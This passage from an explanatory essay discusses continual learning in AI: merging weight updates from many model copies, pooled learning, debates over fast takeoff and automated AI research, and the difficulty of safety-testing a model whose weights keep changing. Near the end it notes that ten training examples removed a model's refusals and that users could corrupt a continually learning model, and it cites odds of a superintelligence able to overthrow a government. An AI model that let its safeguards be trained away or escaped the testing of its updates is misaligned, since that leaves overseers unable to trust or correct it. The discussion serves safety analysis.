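| Train on both examples | (1, 3) | 1 | 4 |

Both copies raised the first weight, so adding their updates counts that change twice. Averaging the updates halves the change to the second weight, because only one copy made it. Training on both examples gives the right answer because the error on each example can correct the changes made for the other.

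Merging gets harder as the number of copies grows. If 1,000 copies each learn an unrelated lesson, averaging their updates shrinks each one to a thousandth of its size. Adding the updates keeps them at full strength, but each one can slightly disturb the other copies' lessons, and these disturbances accumulate. Suppose each update randomly disturbs every other lesson by 1% of the change that lesson required. With 100 copies, the typical total disturbance to a lesson is about 10% of that change. With 10,000, it is about 100%. Disturbances that all push in the same direction would accumulate much faster.

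Merging has worked in experiments under favorable conditions. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained two networks to recognize digits, each on a different set of 600 images. The average of the two networks had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone when they started from the same random weights, but performed badly when they started from different ones. The researchers also trained a shared model across many simulated devices by repeatedly averaging the devices' updates. This saved far more communication when each device had a random mix of digits than when most devices had only two kinds.

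In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues merged copies of an image model that had each been fine-tuned on a different task. They calculated how each copy's weights had changed and added scaled versions of those changes to the original model. Merging two copies kept about 99% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and merging eight kept about 91%. An economy has far more than eight jobs to learn, and a 9% loss would matter if it recurred with each merge.

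Frequent merging helps when the copies share a goal. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a language model on eight groups of chips that combined their updates only once every 500 steps. The model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way, with updates combined at every step. But all eight groups were learning to predict web text, whereas a million deployed copies would be learning different jobs.

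Developers can avoid merging weights by collecting the copies' experience and training one model on it, as the company in *AI 2027* does. The table shows the advantage of training on all the lessons together, which can find weights that suit them all. Developers need permission to use the data, though, and the model must keep its earlier abilities while it learns. Replay could help preserve those abilities, at least while the model has spare capacity.

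One commercial product already learns from pooled experience. *The next big breakthrough* describes Cursor Tab, a model that suggests code edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them train it on the same narrow task. Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users in this way. A person might learn plenty from a single session, but ordinary training needs many examples of each lesson, more than one session provides.

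Pooling therefore works best for lessons that many copies encounter, but much of what makes an employee valuable is specific to one workplace. Patel suggests that self-distillation might extract more from a single session. He imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI could work with someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. If it got a thumbs up, the base model would learn to act as it would with the whole week in its context. Shenfeld and colleagues' results make this plausible for a few skills, but the researchers didn't test it with thousands of users.

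Pooled learning could also run into capacity limits sooner than one AI researcher's discoveries would. Suppose a million copies each bring back 10,000 bits of new information a day, about as much as the facts about 200 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill an empty trillion-parameter model in 200 days. It would take longer if the copies learned some of the same things. Developers could also store details about particular workplaces in separate notes or adapters and keep the shared weights for more general lessons, but then the shared weights wouldn't contain everything learned about every job.

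### Could automated research come first?

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build human-level AI. By November 2026, he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and he expects superintelligence by 2030.

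The main reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where it has solved important open problems but shown little ability to pose deep new questions. Patel thinks this problem-solving ability is even more useful in AI research, because developers mostly care whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. Many advances also combine existing ideas. Researchers were already using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the 2017 transformer paper, and Douglas argues that they could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

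Automated researchers might solve continual learning themselves. In his reply to critics, Patel suggests measuring progress by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. If researchers can measure learning ability this way, AI agents can try many designs and keep the ones that learn fastest. Patel expects such agents to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. On this view, a fast takeoff doesn't have to wait for people to solve continual learning.

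Others also think AI could improve dramatically without learning from deployment. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that even a system trained entirely in a data center could outcompete people. If nobody slows down development, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it around 20%.

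Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but doubts this will lead to a fast takeoff. His Interconnects essay gives three reasons. The first is that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

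Second, adding more agents brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a computer program speeds up when many processors share the work. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be divided among $n$ workers, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

If 90% of AI research can be divided among agents, ten agents make it 5.3 times faster and 100 make it 9.2 times faster, but adding more can never make it more than ten times faster. Similar agents also tend to propose similar ideas. Continual learning could make their ideas more varied by giving copies different experience, but merging the copies often would make them more alike again.

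The third friction is that people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. This would slow research even if AI could do all the technical work.

Lambert and Patel disagree most directly about where new methods come from. Lambert expects AI to become very good at improving existing methods, but worries that this won't produce a new approach such as continual learning. Epoch AI tried and failed to get models to invent a training method, which supports his concern, although the mathematics results show how quickly models' abilities can change.

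Lambert expected 2026 to bring a huge step forward, followed by diminishing returns, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress doubled in a year doesn't settle the dispute. Further doublings in the next few years would be much harder to reconcile with his forecast of roughly linear progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, cautions that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive, because the parts of the job it does badly hold up the rest. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in the same discussion that a failure to solve continual learning, combined with poor generalization, could explain a world without superintelligence in 2036, though he thinks that outcome is unlikely.

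### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, so we can learn little from their limits about how fast takeoff will be. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that researchers will discover a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. His main evidence is that much the same brain design lets people found companies, invent sciences and learn to control unfamiliar machines. An AI with a similar learning algorithm could work out how to do a job it had never seen.

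Byrnes expects this algorithm to need very few resources. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022, that a single consumer graphics card might be enough, and that training might take a couple of weeks. He thinks going from a system that looked irrelevant to a superintelligent one might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and less than two calendar years.

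The takeoff could therefore be sudden even if AI did no AI research. Once a system learned as well as a person, developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and merge the changes in the copies' weights. The argument holds even if merging proves difficult, because developers could still do the rest. Byrnes adds that takeoff would be gradual only if some obstacle let the new AI do impressive work but kept it from superintelligence through years of further research, and he can't think of such an obstacle.

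The brain shows that a physical system can learn continually without the sudden losses seen in neural networks, but not that researchers will soon find an equally good algorithm or that a small team could turn it into superintelligence in two years. Byrnes acknowledges that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs are rare, and his estimates of computing power and research effort are guesses about an algorithm nobody has found.

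Recent results also cast doubt on Byrnes's low expectations for language models. He argues that imitating human text limits them to roughly what humans already know, but Patel reports that an AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. This doesn't refute Byrnes's larger claim, since he is asking for an AI that can found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without help. If he is right, the experiments on forgetting in transformers are no evidence against a fast takeoff by another kind of AI.

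### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release and assume its weights will stay the same. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that continual learning would break this assumption. Transformer quotes her as saying that students of machine learning are taught to keep training and testing separate, and that safety tests of a model that keeps training "may not be valid anymore". Stephanie Chan similarly says in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given at a 2025 conference, that many methods for evaluating models and training them to behave well assume a single fixed model.

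Very little training may invalidate a test, since Zheng and colleagues needed only ten examples to eliminate a model's refusals. They chose those examples for that purpose, but a deployed model would encounter far more than ten examples a day, and some users would try to corrupt it. Copies that learned separately could each behave differently, and if the developer pooled their lessons, one group of users could influence the model that everyone else uses.

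Continual learning would also make it harder to test for dangerous abilities. Byrnes notes that a continually learning AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A low score would then show only what the AI could do that day, but developers would also need to know what it could learn in the following months. Testing how quickly it learns related but harmless skills might help, though this would only estimate the risk.

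The cause of a failure could also be hard to find. Bing Liu told Transformer that models with several learning systems running in parallel can become "really hard to control", because it is unclear which system caused the mistake. Liu also thinks human-level learning would require a system to choose what to learn. Such a system would be harder to test than Cursor Tab, which learns one task from one kind of feedback.

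Developers could let a separate copy of a model learn, test it and release it only if it passed. The Rio Times reports that Fan and colleagues, whose model edited its own weights, want a person to approve every self-made model. Developers could also keep earlier versions to return to and use replay to protect safety behavior as well as skills.

These precautions would bring back some of the delay that continual learning was supposed to remove. If testing each version took two weeks and every version had to pass before training continued, a developer could make at most 26 updates a year, compared with 365 for Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Testing old versions while new ones trained would avoid the delay, but the developer would never have finished testing its newest model, which might already be doing AI research inside the company.
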